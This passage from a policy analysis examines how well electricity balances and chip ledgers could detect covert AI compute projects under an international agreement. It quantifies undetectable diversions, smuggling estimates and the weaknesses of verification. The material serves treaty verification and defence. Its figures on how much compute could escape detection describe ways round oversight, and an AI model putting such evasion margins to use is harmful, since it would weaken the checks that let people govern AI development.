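If the danger of a diversion depends on its share of total energy use, the dangerous amount, W, grows in proportion to throughput, and the undetectable amount stays below it. A balance with a sigma of 0.1% misses diversions of up to 0.33% of the total, whatever the total is.

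How much hidden chips matter therefore depends on the agreement. Replying to readers of its announcement, a member of AI Futures Project wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would confer little advantage under Plan A, but might confer one if the rest of the world had stopped. A hidden project cannot keep up with a growing industry, but it could gain a lead during a long pause. The fixed limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues belong to the second kind of agreement, so the scaling argument applies fully to them.

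### Power is useless without chips

One objection to the table of detectable diversions is that a cluster needs chips as well as power, and the table counts more chips than exist. With a sigma of 1%, enough power for 81 million H100s could go undetected in the world's electricity accounts, about four times the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

The objection is correct about how large a hidden project could be. That size is limited by whichever runs out first:

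hidden computing ≤ the smaller of (undetectable power/power per chip) and (chips nobody has traced).

At present, a hidden project would run out of chips before it ran out of undetectable power. Control over chips would therefore be the main constraint, and the electricity balance would add little until its worldwide sigma fell to about 0.01%. The chip limit also does not apply to declared chips that an operator secretly uses for a prohibited run.

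### A separate ledger of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and the facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the chips, although its search covered only large sites.

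The chip ledger can miss a million chips, or 5% of the stock, while an electricity balance can detect a diversion of 0.33%. But the ledger misses less power. A million H100s would draw 1.3 GW, while a balance of the world's electricity with a sigma of 0.1% would miss up to 10.5 GW. The ledger does better because it counts only chips, while the electricity total also includes uses such as smelters, heaters and trains.

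The scaling argument could apply to the ledger too. If the stock grew tenfold and 5% still went untraced, ten million chips would be missing. However, inspectors can count chips, so the percentage need not stay constant. The supply chain is also narrow. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. The only untraced chips would then be those left from before the agreement, and their number would not grow with the total. They leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis and expect secret chip factories to become feasible if the limits fall far enough.

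Export controls show how far current practice is from that ideal. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. In nuclear safeguards terms, about 50,000 chips, or 37% of receipts, are material unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, put the company's imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. It also traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, but they were worth only $13.4 million in total, the price of about 450 H100s.

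Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate averages two calculations. The first takes alleged diversions totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000.

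The result depends heavily on the share of diversion that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the upper end of the range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. Some cases appear in both calculations, so the combined range is probably too narrow.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on that work. Smuggled chips are also not necessarily hidden, because selling them is legal in China and many may be running in data centres that China would declare under an agreement.

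Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different kind of ledger, in which AI companies log every workload with its chip-hours so that outsiders can check how much goes into improving AI capabilities. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive. On a one-gigawatt campus of H100s, 6% is the work of 46,000 chips. The ledger does not cover chips that a company does not declare.

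### How much a covert project could obtain

AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could covertly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, from the supplement to its scenario on covert projects, assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement.

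With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. At 0.5 kW each, which is reasonable for newer chips, they would draw 100 MW to 1.4 GW. To detect that much in today's world electricity use, a balance would need a sigma of 10 to 130 parts per million. If inspectors could confine the balance to data centres, a sigma of 0.03 to 0.4% would be enough, but a covert project would avoid declared data centres.

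Summarizing the case for the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the share of AI computing capacity in large data centres that countries could declare at about 99%. The remaining 1% is within the supplement's range for a covert project. They estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

One reader of the announcement by AI Futures Project argued that researchers would probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to reach superhuman ability on modest hardware, in which case an accurate count of chips would not help. Another replied that most progress in algorithms depends on scale. If the first reader is right, W falls far faster than the efficiency of chips suggests, and every method based on power or chip counts fails.

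Another reader was less worried about covert projects than the authors were, and preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain because machines are easier to control than ideas. In this reader's personal judgement, espionage had over a 70% chance of exposing such a project, and hidden processors mostly break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, 100,000 would shrink to about 33,000 in five years. Such failures would help a chip ledger but not an electricity balance, because the diverter can draw fresh power every day.

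The scenario assumes that American leaders will accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way. A commenter on the project's site thought they might take over the AI companies instead. The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% depends on competent American enforcement, so a less committed government would leave more room for diversion. In *Plan A*, a list of further research published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that much remains uncertain and includes covert projects among the areas that need work.

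### What the 1,000 TW row assumes

The largest system in the tables is an extrapolation rather than a forecast. In the economic model in AI Futures Project's scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If electricity use grew by the same factor, it would reach about 640 TW. Few economists expect growth anywhere near this fast, and energy use could grow more slowly than output.

The row carries over several assumptions from present-day metering:

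- Relative errors stay between 0.01% and 1%, although the instruments would be many generations newer.
- Part of the error is common to the entire system, as if one calibration chain or one loss model served all of it.
- Somebody measures or estimates every flow across the boundary. Much of the energy might instead come from solar panels wired directly to the machines they supply.
- One H100-equivalent still needs 1.3 kW. At that scale the number of chips is only a way of expressing power, since nobody would be running H100s.

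Much of a system that used 1,000 TW might have to be in space, where no utility has ever closed an energy balance, because of the heat it would release. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,000 TW of heat is about 2 watts per square metre, similar to the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air.

The undetectable amount depends most on the assumption about shared error. With a shared error of 0.1%, a diversion of 3.3 TW could go undetected in a 1,000 TW system, which is slightly more than all the electricity the world uses today. The undetectable amount would be 520 MW, about 6,000 times less, if the errors in the same meters were independent.
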